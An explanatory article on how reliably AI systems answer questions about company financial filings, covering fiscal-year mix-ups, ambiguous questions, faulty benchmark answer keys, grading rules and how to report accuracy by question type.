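ChatGPT's accuracy was 33 points lower for companies with unusual fiscal years, but confusion about dates can't explain the whole gap. It got about 98 of the 170 questions about these companies wrong. Based on Daloopa's error counts, at most 41 of ChatGPT's errors across all 500 questions were about the period, because the rest fall into other categories, though the category for misinterpreted questions may also include some mistakes about dates. Many of these companies are probably Japanese or Indian, and their reports may be harder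 to find or read.

Daloopa sells the database that came first in this test, so neither this test nor Daloopa's later one, by Kim and Huang, is independent. In the later test, agents scored 5.6 points higher on US companies than on others, and Kim and Huang traced the gap to how fiscal years are named. The closest independent result comes from Finance Agent's general quantitative questions, where the best score was 81.8%, but most of those questions need more than a single figure.

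One of Daloopa's examples shows how hard such a mistake is to notice. The question was about the value of overseas building work that Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, still had to complete at the end of fiscal 2022. The reference answer is 10,969 million yen, but ChatGPT and Grok both answered 14,569 million, which Daloopa identifies as the figure for fiscal 2023. Grok labeled its figure as being for the year ended March 31, 2023, which is fiscal 2022 under the usual Japanese naming. A reader would have to open the company's report to discover the error.

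Comparing companies with different fiscal years takes extra calculation even when every label is clear. Larkfield's fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so it shares only six months with a competitor's calendar 2025. Suppose Larkfield's revenue was $5,000 million in fiscal 2025, $2,450 million in the six months to December 2024, and $2,600 million in the six months to December 2025. Its revenue for calendar 2025 would be 5,000 − 2,450 + 2,600 = $5,150 million. The agent needs the annual report for the first figure and the quarterly report for December 2025 for the other two. If it compares the two companies' annual reports instead, it will be comparing different periods, even if it copies every number correctly.

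## What happens when a question has more than one correct reading?

A question about a company's accounts can have several correct answers if it doesn't specify the part of the company, the measure or the period. Language models often pick one reading without saying which. The figure they give appears in the filing, but it may not be the one the person wanted.

One example is the question "What was Meta's operating income in 2023?" Meta (2024) reported $46.75 billion for the whole company. Its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook and Instagram, earned $62.87 billion. The segment earned more than the company because the other segment, Reality Labs, lost about $16.1 billion. An analyst who divides the segment's profit by the company's revenue of $134.90 billion gets an operating margin of 46.6% instead of the company's actual 34.7%.

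### Five things a question can leave open

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) sorts these ambiguities into five kinds and tests models on them. The period and filing examples below come from the companies' own results, and the others come from the paper's test.

| What is open | Question | One reading | Another reading | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Meta's operating income | $46.75 billion, whole company | $62.87 billion, one segment | 94 |
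| Measure | Growth in Workday's operating income | 126.8%, standard accounting rules | 26%, adjusted measure | 63 |
| Accounting policy | General Electric's revenue | $67.95 billion, all revenue | $26.79 billion, only revenue recorded at a single point in time | 9 |
| Period | Meta's operating income to December 2023 | $46.75 billion, full year | $16.38 billion, last quarter | 7 |
| Filing | General Electric's 2023 revenue | $67.95 billion, original report | $35.35 billion, restated a year later | 0 |

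Whether a company's earnings rose or fell can depend on the measure used. GE Aerospace (2025), formerly General Electric, reported that its 2024 earnings per share from continuing operations fell 27% to $6.09 under standard accounting rules, while its adjusted earnings per share rose 56% to $4.60.

The choice of filing can do the same. In April 2024 the company split off its energy business, GE Vernova. General Electric explained in a filing that it would move GE Vernova's past results to discontinued operations, which are not part of reported revenue. That is why its 2023 revenue is so much lower in later documents. Revenue for 2024 was $38.70 billion, so growth depends on which 2023 figure a system finds:

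- Restated figure: 38.70 / 35.35 − 1 = 9.5%
- Original figure: 38.70 / 67.95 − 1 = −43.0%

Only the first compares the same businesses in both years. FinInteract has no questions of this kind because it found few filings with a suitable pair of figures.

The accounting policy example is weak, since few people would call $26.79 billion General Electric's revenue. Wang and colleagues found the same fault in most of their nine policy questions. No model asked the user about accounting policy, but neither did the two people who tried the test, so we can learn little about models from this result.

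### How models did on FinInteract

The test has 173 questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese, about 61 companies. GPT-5 wrote each question from a passage in a filing. It also wrote the default reading a non-expert would supposedly assume, the intended reading, and a hidden note that settles which one the user means. For Meta, the note specifies company-wide results for 2023 under US accounting standards. Two finance professionals reviewed the questions.

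The table shows the percentage of the time that five models gave the intended answer. At first, the models had only a passage containing both figures. Then they could also ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the hidden note. In the last column, they had the note itself.

| Model | Passage only | Passage and questions | Passage and note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 95.4 |
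| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 4.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3 | 11.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8 | 28.9 | 91.9 |

All five models could pick out the right figure when it was clear which one the user wanted. Of the five, only GPT-5 did better when it could ask the user questions, and 11 of the 16 models in the full study did not improve. The models did use the chance to ask. GPT-4o, for example, asked an average of 4.7 questions, but in 87% of its wrong answers it still did not settle on a figure after the user had replied.

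Seven newer models tried a sample of 50 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 46% from the passage alone and 44% when it could also ask a question. People who could ask one yes-or-no question scored 30%. The median question in the full test has four plausible readings. One yes-or-no reply can at best narrow these to two, so some of the difficulty comes from the rules of the test.

Every question in the test is ambiguous by design, so these scores don't show how often models misread ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues also dropped questions if GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini reached the intended answer without the note in two or more of ten attempts, which makes the remaining questions harder for those models.

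### What a single reference answer hides

Most tests of financial question answering store one reference answer per question. If the question is ambiguous, a model can score a point by guessing the same reading as the person who wrote the answer key. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by grading the same GPT-4o answers against two readings of each question. When the model had only the passage as context, 37.0% of its answers matched the default reading and 12.1% matched the one the user intended. A test that used the default readings as its key would therefore overstate the model's accuracy on what the user meant by a factor of 3.1.

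That ratio comes from one model in one condition. For GPT-5 with only the passage, the ratio was 1.6 (10.4% against 6.4%). When GPT-5 could ask questions, more of its answers matched the intended reading than the default one.

A real answer key would also contain a mix of readings. Five people who saw the questions and passages without the notes chose the default 66% of the time and the intended reading 34%. GPT-4o would score about 28.5% against a key in those proportions (0.66 × 37.0 + 0.34 × 12.1), or 2.4 times its score on the intended readings. The default is an unreliable guide to what a key would contain. In the Meta question, for example, the default is the segment's $62.87 billion, although Meta's own headline figure is $46.75 billion.

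Fewer than 8% of the people choosing answers reported noticing a second defensible one. Someone writing test questions could easily miss the ambiguity too.

### Why models use the figure they are given

Models can often recognize that a question is ambiguous, but they rarely ask for clarification when answering it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on general-knowledge questions. Most of them identified a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time, and less often when given retrieved passages. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed essential facts from finance exam questions and found that general-purpose models tended to guess.

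*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, October 2026) shows more closely how this happens, using questions about Indian mutual funds. The questions are not about company accounts, but in both cases a model receives a figure and has to work out what it measures.

In one condition, a lookup tool returned a single figure whose label did not make clear what it measured. In another, it returned all the candidate figures with clear labels. On questions where the single figure was not the one the user wanted, three models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when they saw only that figure, and 7 wrong answers when they saw all the clearly labeled candidates.

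One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned 84,955 under the label "growth". That was the change in the funds' assets, which also includes market gains. GPT-4.1 reported it as a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), 2.9 times the true figure of 29,329 crore.

A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did better in a later run. It got 38 of 126 questions wrong and flagged the gap or asked the user in the other 88. But Gemini 3.8 Flash got 99 of the same questions wrong, so progress is uneven. All these counts come from questions chosen to expose the problem, so they don't estimate how often it occurs in practice.

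### Why a source check passes these answers

A source check tests whether each figure in an answer appears in the cited passage. Both of Meta's operating income figures and the 84,955 would pass.

Yadav and colleagues tried a stronger check by having GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers, each based on a single figure. Of these, 44 mislabeled the figure, for example by calling a change in assets a net inflow. The judge caught 17 of the 44 when given the data and the user's intended meaning. With a dictionary explaining what each field measured, it caught 40, but it also rejected 23 of 61 acceptable answers, up from 15 without the dictionary.

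A judge in everyday use would not have access to the user's intended meaning. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol still identified 40 of the 44 false labels when it had the dictionary, but it passed 42 of 52 answers that were based on an unintended reading of a vague question and did not state that reading. Such answers fit the question as worded but omit the reading used, and a judge will miss that omission unless its instructions require answers to state their reading.

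### Clear labels and stated assumptions

Clear labels help most when the right figure is among those supplied. Yadav and colleagues gave three small models the same single figure with an accurate label. When the new label showed that the figure belonged to a different company, fund or method, false labels fell from 42 to 10 of 54 answers. When the figure was closely related to the one requested, such as a change in assets instead of a net inflow, false labels barely fell, from 59 to 57 of 72 answers. Revenue and adjusted revenue are also closely related, so a system that retrieves only one of them may still report it as the other.

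The simplest safeguard is for the user to specify the entity, measure, period and filing. For example, "Meta's company-wide operating income for 2023, from its annual report" has one answer. Models tested on FinInteract scored above 90% when given this kind of information.

When a question has more than one correct reading, the system can state the basis of its answer and name the main alternative. For example, Larkfield's operating margin rose 1.0 percentage point in fiscal 2025 as reported, but fell 1.0 point excluding restructuring charges. The system can give both figures in one sentence and let the reader choose. Yadav and colleagues recommend that the system first use any information it already has about the user, then state the basis and alternatives, and ask the user only when there is no sensible basis to use. They did not test whether labeling every figure this way prevents mistakes.

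An answer that gives both readings still has to put one first. Each Indian fund comes in two versions with different fees, and most models listed both returns when the data labeled them. In 130 of 145 such answers, the return from the table's first column came first, so the table's layout would usually determine which return a reader gets if they take only the first number.

### The cost of asking too often

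Asking for clarification works better when the system first checks what is missing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 go through a checklist of entity, period, measure, accounting basis and filing version, ask about anything unresolved, and answer only when it had settled each point. Its accuracy on 50 questions rose from 34% to 46%. When it had to ask about every question and had no checklist, it scored 10%. The gain from the checklist was only six questions, so it could be due to chance.

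In a similar check on the fund questions, Yadav and colleagues told a small open-weight model to compare what the question asked for with what each field measured before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none, and questions back to the user rose from 1 to 33. The model asked in 21 of 53 cases even when the data was clearly labeled and it had no need to ask.

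Yadav and colleagues calculated that the check was better than both always asking and answering as before only if an unnecessary question was between half as bad as a wrong answer and about equally bad. If an unnecessary question is less than half as bad, always asking is better. This could easily be the case for a figure going into a loan decision, where a reply takes seconds and an error could be expensive.

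Limiting how many questions a model asks can reduce the burden on users. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks. They counted each question as one unit of user attention, plus up to two more if it was hard to read or avoidable. Limiting models to between one and three questions reduced attention use by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Having the model check each proposed question against the user's earlier replies reduced attention use by another 13%.

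Clarifying questions can also make people less careful when checking the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Those who first answered two clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the responses that contained a planted error, while the others accepted 39%.

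People who had answered the assistant's questions were also more likely to accept a wrong response when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). The study did not involve financial figures, but an analyst who has told a system that "operating income" means the whole company's may also be less likely to notice that the figure is for the wrong year.

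## How far can published accuracy figures be trusted?

Readers can use published accuracy figures to distinguish a weak system from a strong one, but few figures are precise enough to distinguish a system that is 95% accurate from one that is 99% accurate, because wrong reference answers and grading mistakes can each affect several answers in every hundred. Some faults raise the score and others lower it.

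| Source of error | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Too low |
| Strict grading | Too low |
| Loose grading | Too high |
| Test questions in the model's training data | Too high |
| Mistakes by an AI judge | Either |

### Wrong reference answers

To build FinanceReasoning, Tang and colleagues checked 1,330 questions from four public datasets. Two of these, CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA whose solutions are computer programs. The other two, FinCode and FinanceMath, contain general finance problems.

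| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | Share updated, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.21 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.72 |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.89 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.00 |

In the two datasets based on company reports, 74 of the 1,083 reference answers (6.8%) needed correcting. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have scored about 93%.

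Faults like these matter more as models improve. Suppose 6.8% of reference answers are wrong, equally often for easy and hard questions. About 9% of the answers marked wrong would then be correct for a model with 60% true accuracy, and 56% for a model with 95% true accuracy. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* reviewed 100 errors and attributed 7 to faulty questions or references. That share may therefore understate the problem for newer models.

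Tang and colleagues describe five kinds of fault, with an example of each.

| Fault | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable question | Debt due in 2006, from a table that starts in 2007 | Asks about 2011 instead |
| Ambiguous question | "Change" in a company's cost of revenue, which could be −3,015 or −5.81% | Asks for the percentage change |
| Missing steps | A statistical test whose solution skips most of the working | Adds the steps; the answer stays 0.938 |
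| Wrong answer | The yearly return on a bond held for four years | 3.77% becomes 8.71% |
| Loose grading | Three-year return on a fund that gained 14%, then lost 10% and 2% | Asks for three decimal places: 0.548% |

The old solution to the bond problem calculated interest from the purchase price instead of the face value, and it didn't add that interest to the return. As printed, the program gives 1.99%, which doesn't match its reference answer.

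The first repaired question is still faulty. It asks for the debt due in 2011 "as of December 31, 2011", but the table shows what the company owed at the end of 2006. The reference answer, 9.562%, is the 2011 payment as a share of all the debt, which the question does not clearly ask for.

Models can help find wrong reference answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reviewed the answers that an AI judge had marked wrong and revised the reference whenever the human annotator was at fault. This method tends to raise scores, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference is never reviewed.

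Tests outside finance have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that in a similar check of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the models' shared answer was right for 61 of the 69 disputed questions.

### How the corrections changed scores

Tang and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models on the original questions with the looser grading rules, then on the revised questions with a 0.2% tolerance. The table shows accuracy in percent.

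| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3, before | DeepSeek-V3, after | DeepSeek-R1, before | DeepSeek-R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 61.76 | 85.41 | 60.88 | 87.42 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 89.24 | 91.67 | 89.58 | 93.75 |
| FinCode | 80.85 | 87.72 | 82.98 | 95.74 |
| FinanceMath | 58.50 | 59.50 | 71.00 | 83.50 |

(The 87.72 must be a misprint. With 47 questions, 41 right answers give 87.23% and 42 give 89.36%.)

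Corrected answers can't explain most of the rise on CodeFinQA. DeepSeek-R1 gained 211 right answers there, but Tang and colleagues updated only 113 questions, so at least 98 of the gains must have another cause. A tighter tolerance can't be the cause, because it can only lower a score. The most likely cause is that the new version specifies the units, sign, percentage format and number of decimals. FinQA stores many percentages as fractions, so an answer of 9.98 fails a plain comparison with a reference of 0.0998. The original score probably depended heavily on whether the model guessed the format.

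The changes also affected which model scored higher on CodeFinQA. DeepSeek-V3 led by seven questions on the original version, and DeepSeek-R1 led by 16 on the revised one, although gaps this small could be due to chance. On FinanceMath, DeepSeek-R1's lead grew from 12.5 to 24 points.

### Loose and strict grading

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, checked the grading in detail before studying whether a model's internal activity can reveal its errors. The grader accepts an answer within 2% of the reference. It also tries multiplying the answer by 100, 0.01, 1,000 and 0.001, to allow for different ways of writing percentages and thousands.

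On FinQA, 58% to 61% of the answers the grader accepted matched the reference only after rescaling, nearly always because the model gave a percentage and the reference was a fraction. Qwen3-8B, one of the three models tested, scored 69.9%, but the same answers would have scored below 30% without rescaling.

Rescaling can also make real scale errors count as correct. If the reference is 576, then 576,000 and 0.576 both pass. Wang found that such matches, where the unit can be determined only from context, made up 0.9% to 1.4% of FinQA answers and 2.9% to 5.1% of TAT-QA answers. Some of these answers may be correct. Sign errors never pass, because all the multipliers are positive.

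Even a 2% tolerance can accept a figure from the wrong year. Larkfield's operating margin before restructuring charges was 11.0% in 2025 and 11.2% in 2023. The two differ by 1.8% in relative terms, so a model that gave the 2023 figure for 2025 would still be marked correct.

Tang and colleagues' 0.2% tolerance would catch that mistake, but a strict rule can also reject reasonable answers. In their cost of revenue example, the company's own table gives the change as −6%. Either rule would mark a model wrong for copying this figure, because −6 is about 3% away from −5.81.

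### What grading mistakes mean for a score of 95%

Wang had GPT-5.4-mini regrade 120 answers. It agreed with the original grader on 54 of the 60 answers marked right and 56 of the 60 marked wrong. Most disagreements were about units and formats, and on those GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts varied from run to run. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the original grader's verdicts are wrong, with about as many right answers marked wrong as wrong answers marked right. Any errors in the reference answers would add to that rate.

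A grader's errors could be called balanced if it wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects. The errors then cancel out, so a system that scores 95% has a true accuracy of 95%. But if 5% of the verdicts are wrong, half of the answers marked incorrect are correct, and the grader has accepted half of all incorrect answers, which seems unlikely.

More plausibly, each verdict has the same chance of being wrong. If that chance is e and the true accuracy is t, then

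score = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e.

The table solves this for two scores.

| Chance of a wrong verdict | Score of a perfect system | True accuracy behind a score of 95% | True accuracy behind a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 98.9% | 71.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 100% | 72.2% |
| 6% | 94% | above 100%, so only luck explains it | 72.7% |

Because of marking mistakes, a score of 95% could come from a system that is wrong once in 20 answers or from one that is almost never wrong. A score of 70% is much more informative, because the same mistakes change it by only two or three points. Wang's estimate comes from 120 answers by one small model, so other tests need their own checks. A company that wants to know whether its system is 95% or 99% accurate would have to review by hand the answers marked wrong and a sample of those marked right.

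### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can reproduce an answer without working it out. FinQA and TAT-QA have been public since 2021, so newer models may well have been trained on them. They may also have been trained on the company filings behind the questions, which in FinQA date from 1999 to 2019, and could give a company's revenue without using the page provided.

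Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FrontierFinance* that memorization distorts scores on older finance tests, but they don't measure by how much. One way to look for memorization is to check whether models repeat wrong reference answers. A sound calculation for the bond question gives 8.71%, so a model that returns the old reference answer of 3.77% has probably seen that answer.

Test makers can keep their questions private, as Vals AI does with most of Finance Agent, but then outsiders can't check the reference answers. FrontierFinance published all 220 of its questions and answer keys, which allowed an outsider to audit them.

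### An audit of 220 answer keys

The 2026 audit appeared in theagenticanalyst, a Substack newsletter by a former hedge fund analyst. It found faults in 163 of FrontierFinance's 220 answer keys (74%). According to the audit, 75 of those keys were faulty enough to cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

FrontierFinance comes from Samaya AI, whose software investors use for research. Most of its questions ask for long answers instead of single figures. Each answer key is a checklist, averaging 52 items, and an answer's score is the share of items it meets. According to Zhang and colleagues, finance experts wrote the keys and two further panels reviewed them.

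Several of the faults involve company figures:

- A question asks for the volume of beer that Molson Coors sold, but 52 of the 53 essential data items check net sales.
- A question dated October 9, 2025 asks for the debts of Simon Property Group, a shopping mall owner, at the latest reported quarter. The key uses March 31.
- A question about Norwegian Cruise Line has 199 items, of which 191 reproduce one analyst's debt model, including its assumptions.
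- A key gives two makers of cash machines 59% of a $25.29 billion market, or about $15 billion, but puts their revenue from the business at $2.6 billion each.

Some of the audit's criticisms are weaker than others. It describes the Simon figures as two quarters out of date, but the September quarter had ended only nine days earlier, so the June quarter was almost certainly the latest one reported. The cash machine figures might also be consistent if the market shares are based on the number of machines instead of revenue.

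The 74% figure sounds worse than it is, because a single bad item makes a key faulty. If each item independently had a 2.5% chance of being wrong, about 73% of 52-item keys would contain at least one error. The 75 serious cases matter more for scores.

The analyst had two AI models, GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, check 73 of the keys the audit had flagged, mixed with 20 that had seemed sound, without telling them which were which. Both models found problems in 67 of the 73 flagged keys (92%) and 5 of the 20 others (25%), so the flagged keys were clearly worse. The models agreed much less about which faults would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. GPT counted 54 keys with such faults and Claude counted 29, which are 25% and 13% of all 220 keys, compared with the audit's figure of 34%. The models did not check the other 90 of the 163 flagged keys.

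The audit also reports that all eleven published systems scored lower in categories with more faulty answer keys. This is weak evidence that the faults lowered the scores, because there are only six categories and open-ended questions are harder both to answer and to write keys for.

Both sides have an interest in the result. The analyst is a self-described competitor of Samaya, and Samaya reports in *frontier finance* that its own system leads with 50.8%, against 49.2% for Claude Fable 5. Samaya also keeps about 4,300 similar questions for internal development, so its system may be better suited to the way its experts write answer keys. As of November 28, 2026, Samaya's page did not mention the audit, and a search found no reply.

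Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are subjective but argue that averaging over many items keeps the comparison fair. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove a consistent preference for one firm's way of answering.

Having three AI judges vote on each item has the same weakness. An ambiguous item can mislead all three, and voting cannot correct a wrong answer key. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but that assumes their mistakes are unrelated.

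The 1.6-point lead is therefore too small to show which system is better. Larger gaps are more convincing. For example, GPT 5.5 scored 20.7% with web search alone and 43.5% with a set of finance tools, graded against the same answer keys.

The same analyst found far fewer faults in two other finance tests. In BigFinanceBench, by Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), 12% of the public questions had problems. In Kim and Huang's FinRetrieval, where each answer is a single figure, about 11 of the 500 reference answers (2.2%) were wrong. Those answers came from the same database that the agents could use. Where the database was wrong, an agent would be marked right for copying the mistake and wrong for giving the correct figure from the filing.

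### Right number, wrong working

A model can reach the correct number by a wrong method. If the question asks for Larkfield's 2025 operating margin before restructuring charges, a model that doesn't add the charges back still gets the correct answer, 11.0%, because there were none that year. The same method gives 10.0% for 2024, when the correct answer is 12.0%.

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's working as well as its final answer. It uses 290 question templates with known solution steps and fills each with ten sets of numbers, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorized answers. A step earns credit only if its result is within 5% of the reference, and the amount of credit depends on how closely its wording resembles the reference step. The working counts for 90% of the combined score and the final answer for 10%.

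GPT-5 got 82.03% of the final answers right but had a combined score of 66.57. Correct steps in different words also lose marks, so the gap doesn't mean that 15% of its answers had the right number and wrong working. Llama-3.1's combined score (53.99) was higher than its accuracy on final answers (32.72%).

Xie and colleagues conclude that a correct answer does not guarantee correct working, but they don't establish how often one is correct without the other. When experts rated 100 responses, their scores for the working and for the final answer correlated above 0.94, so large mismatches were probably uncommon in that sample.

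Other tests check the working more directly. In *FinReasoning* (2026), experts verify that a calculation uses the right fields, dates and records, so a model can't get credit for reaching the right number by chance. BigFinanceBench awards points for individual steps.

Checking a model's steps against a reference method helps only if that method is sound. FinQA's reference answer to a question about Garmin uses an unsound method, because it applies the value of a new option to shares from earlier grants. The reported fall of 400,000 shares is largely due to that value rising from $9.48 to $20.01.

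A better estimate for 2005 uses $7.28, the average value of options granted in 2004. That gives 8,249 / 7.28 = 1,133 thousand shares vested in 2005. The estimate is rough because some options that vested in 2005 were probably granted before 2004 at other values. Garmin's accounts imply about 1,123 thousand in 2006, so the number may hardly have changed, but a model that answered "almost no change" would be marked wrong on both the number and the calculation.

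## What does accuracy by question type reveal, and how should it be reported?

Accuracy by question type shows where a system is weak, and it lets a firm estimate how well the system would answer the firm's own questions. An overall score holds only for the mix of questions in the test. A report should therefore give the score, the number of questions and the margin of error for each type.

### How an average hides risk

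An overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each group of questions:

overall accuracy = sum of (each group's share of the questions × accuracy on that group)

The table applies this formula to the best system that Chen and colleagues tested on FinQA, first with FinQA's mix of questions and then with a workload of longer questions.

| Steps | Accuracy, % | Share in FinQA, % | Points added | Share in longer workload, % | Points added |
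|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.61 | 59.10 | 39.96 | 20 | 13.52 |
| Two | 59.08 | 32.71 | 19.33 | 40 | 23.63 |
| Three or more | 22.78 | 8.19 | 1.87 | 40 | 9.11 |
| Total | | 100 | 61.1 | 100 | 46.3 |

The same system's score drops from 61% to 46%, although its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed. The second estimate also has a larger margin of error, about 4.3 points compared with 2.8, because 40% of the weight now falls on roughly 79 test questions.

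Re-weighting corrects only for the mix of question types. It assumes that the firm's two-step questions are as hard as FinQA's, which come with the right page and a small table. If the firm's system has to search long filings, its accuracy could be well below 46%.

A different mix of questions can also change which model is best. Nandula gave small models seven groups of 125 answerable questions. Qwen3.5-9B came first with 82.7%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% on figures in prose to 96% on distinguishing quarterly figures from year-to-date ones. The runner-up, gpt-oss-20b, scored 74.4% overall and 73% on prose. It would be the better choice for a firm if prose made up more than about 45% of the workload and the remaining questions were spread evenly over the other six groups.

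Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, describe a public leaderboard that gives each model an average score across tasks as different as FinQA questions, credit scoring and predicting share prices. In their terms, benchmarking ranks models against each other, while evaluation tests whether a system meets a particular user's expectations, which is what a bank needs if it wants to use a model to read borrowers' accounts.

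### From model cards to current guidance

Reporting results by group draws heavily on research on fairness. Face recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered these errors only after the systems were in use. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page model card with each model. The card gives accuracy for each relevant group, with confidence intervals and the reasons for choosing those groups.

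A model card also gives results for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were White, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Averages can hide a weak combination in financial questions too. A system might do well on mixed questions overall because most of them are short, yet fail on the few long ones.

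The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. *AI RMF 1.0*, its general framework for managing AI risk, advises always pairing accuracy figures with test sets that represent expected use. It treats breaking down the results as optional, saying that accuracy measurements "may include" it. A companion page, *Measure*, recommends looking beyond averages for concentrated failures that could be harmful. Its examples are mostly groups of people, such as those of a particular age or race. NIST is now revising the framework.

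A more specific draft, on automated tests of language models, was open for comment until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. Outsiders can use those results to calculate accuracy for whatever groups of questions matter to them.

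In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published similar advice. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators identify the parts of a skill and measure them separately. All this guidance is general, so a firm still has to decide which groups of questions matter for company accounts.

### Accuracy by company size and year

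Company size and year make a large difference when a model answers from memory. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions about the yearly revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022. The models had no filing to read, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B answered 54.17% of the questions about 2017 correctly and 6.32% of those about 1995. All four models that answered the full set also did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on the three years before.

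For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A 30% chance of being right about one company would become a 54% chance for a company ten times as large. The odds of a wrong figure also rose, by about 21%. Both could rise because the model sometimes gave no figure, which presumably happened more often with small companies. Reporting only the percentage correct would hide this pattern, because it treats wrong and missing figures alike.

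These results don't directly apply to a system that reads the filing, because it doesn't need to remember the figure. But if its search fails and the model answers from memory, it will probably do worst on small companies and older years. Comparable results for systems that read filings seem to be lacking, partly because FinQA, FAITH and Nandula's test all cover large companies.

The filer status on the cover of each US 10-K is a convenient way to group companies by size. Under the definitions in *Fin-RATE*, a large accelerated filer has a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $700 million. An accelerated filer has a float between $75 million and $700 million and revenue of at least $100 million. A smaller reporting company has a float below $250 million or revenue below $100 million. A company with a $200 million float and $150 million in revenue fits both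 of the last two definitions, so grouping companies by float alone is simpler.

A tester also has to decide how many companies of each size to include. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* describes a sample balanced, where possible, by size, country, industry and year. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests models on checking Canadian filings against international accounting standards, keeps its 329 filings in the proportions the researchers found. About 30% are from mining and exploration companies, and large banks are rare.

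The second approach gives an overall score closer to everyday work, but it includes too few large banks to measure accuracy on them. Its results also depend on when the researchers collected the filings, nearly half of which cover a quarter ending on June 30. A balanced sample is more useful if the firm knows its own mix, because every group has enough questions and the weighting formula can restore the real proportions.

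### How many questions each group needs

Scores for small groups are very imprecise. If a system gets 8 of 10 questions right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%. The interval's two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 55% to 105% here, and the upper end is impossible.

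| Right answers | 95% Wilson interval, % |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49 to 94 |
| 40 of 50 | 67 to 89 |
| 100 of 125 | 72 to 86 |
| 400 of 500 | 76 to 83 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77 to 82 |

A tester needs about 460 questions to measure an accuracy of about 95% to within two points (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456), and about 1,800 to measure it to within one point.

A perfect score on a 300-question test can't rule out an error rate near 1%. A system that is wrong 1% of the time still has a 4.9% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly (0.99³⁰⁰).

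These calculations assume that errors on different questions are unrelated, but a model that misreads the units in one filing may get several questions about it wrong. If a tester writes ten questions on each filing and the results within a filing have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 460 to about 870. Writing fewer questions on each of more filings reduces this problem.

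NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The intervals above are for the broader population, which is what matters to a firm buying a system. They are wider than intervals for the fixed set, so two models can differ clearly on a test without differing clearly on the broader population.

### What a sound report contains

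The report should list its groups before anyone runs the test, so that the tester can't pick the ones that happen to look good. For company accounts, a reasonable set would be:

| Factor | Groups |
|---|---|
| Steps | Lookup; one; two; three or more |
| Evidence | Table-only; text-only; mixed |
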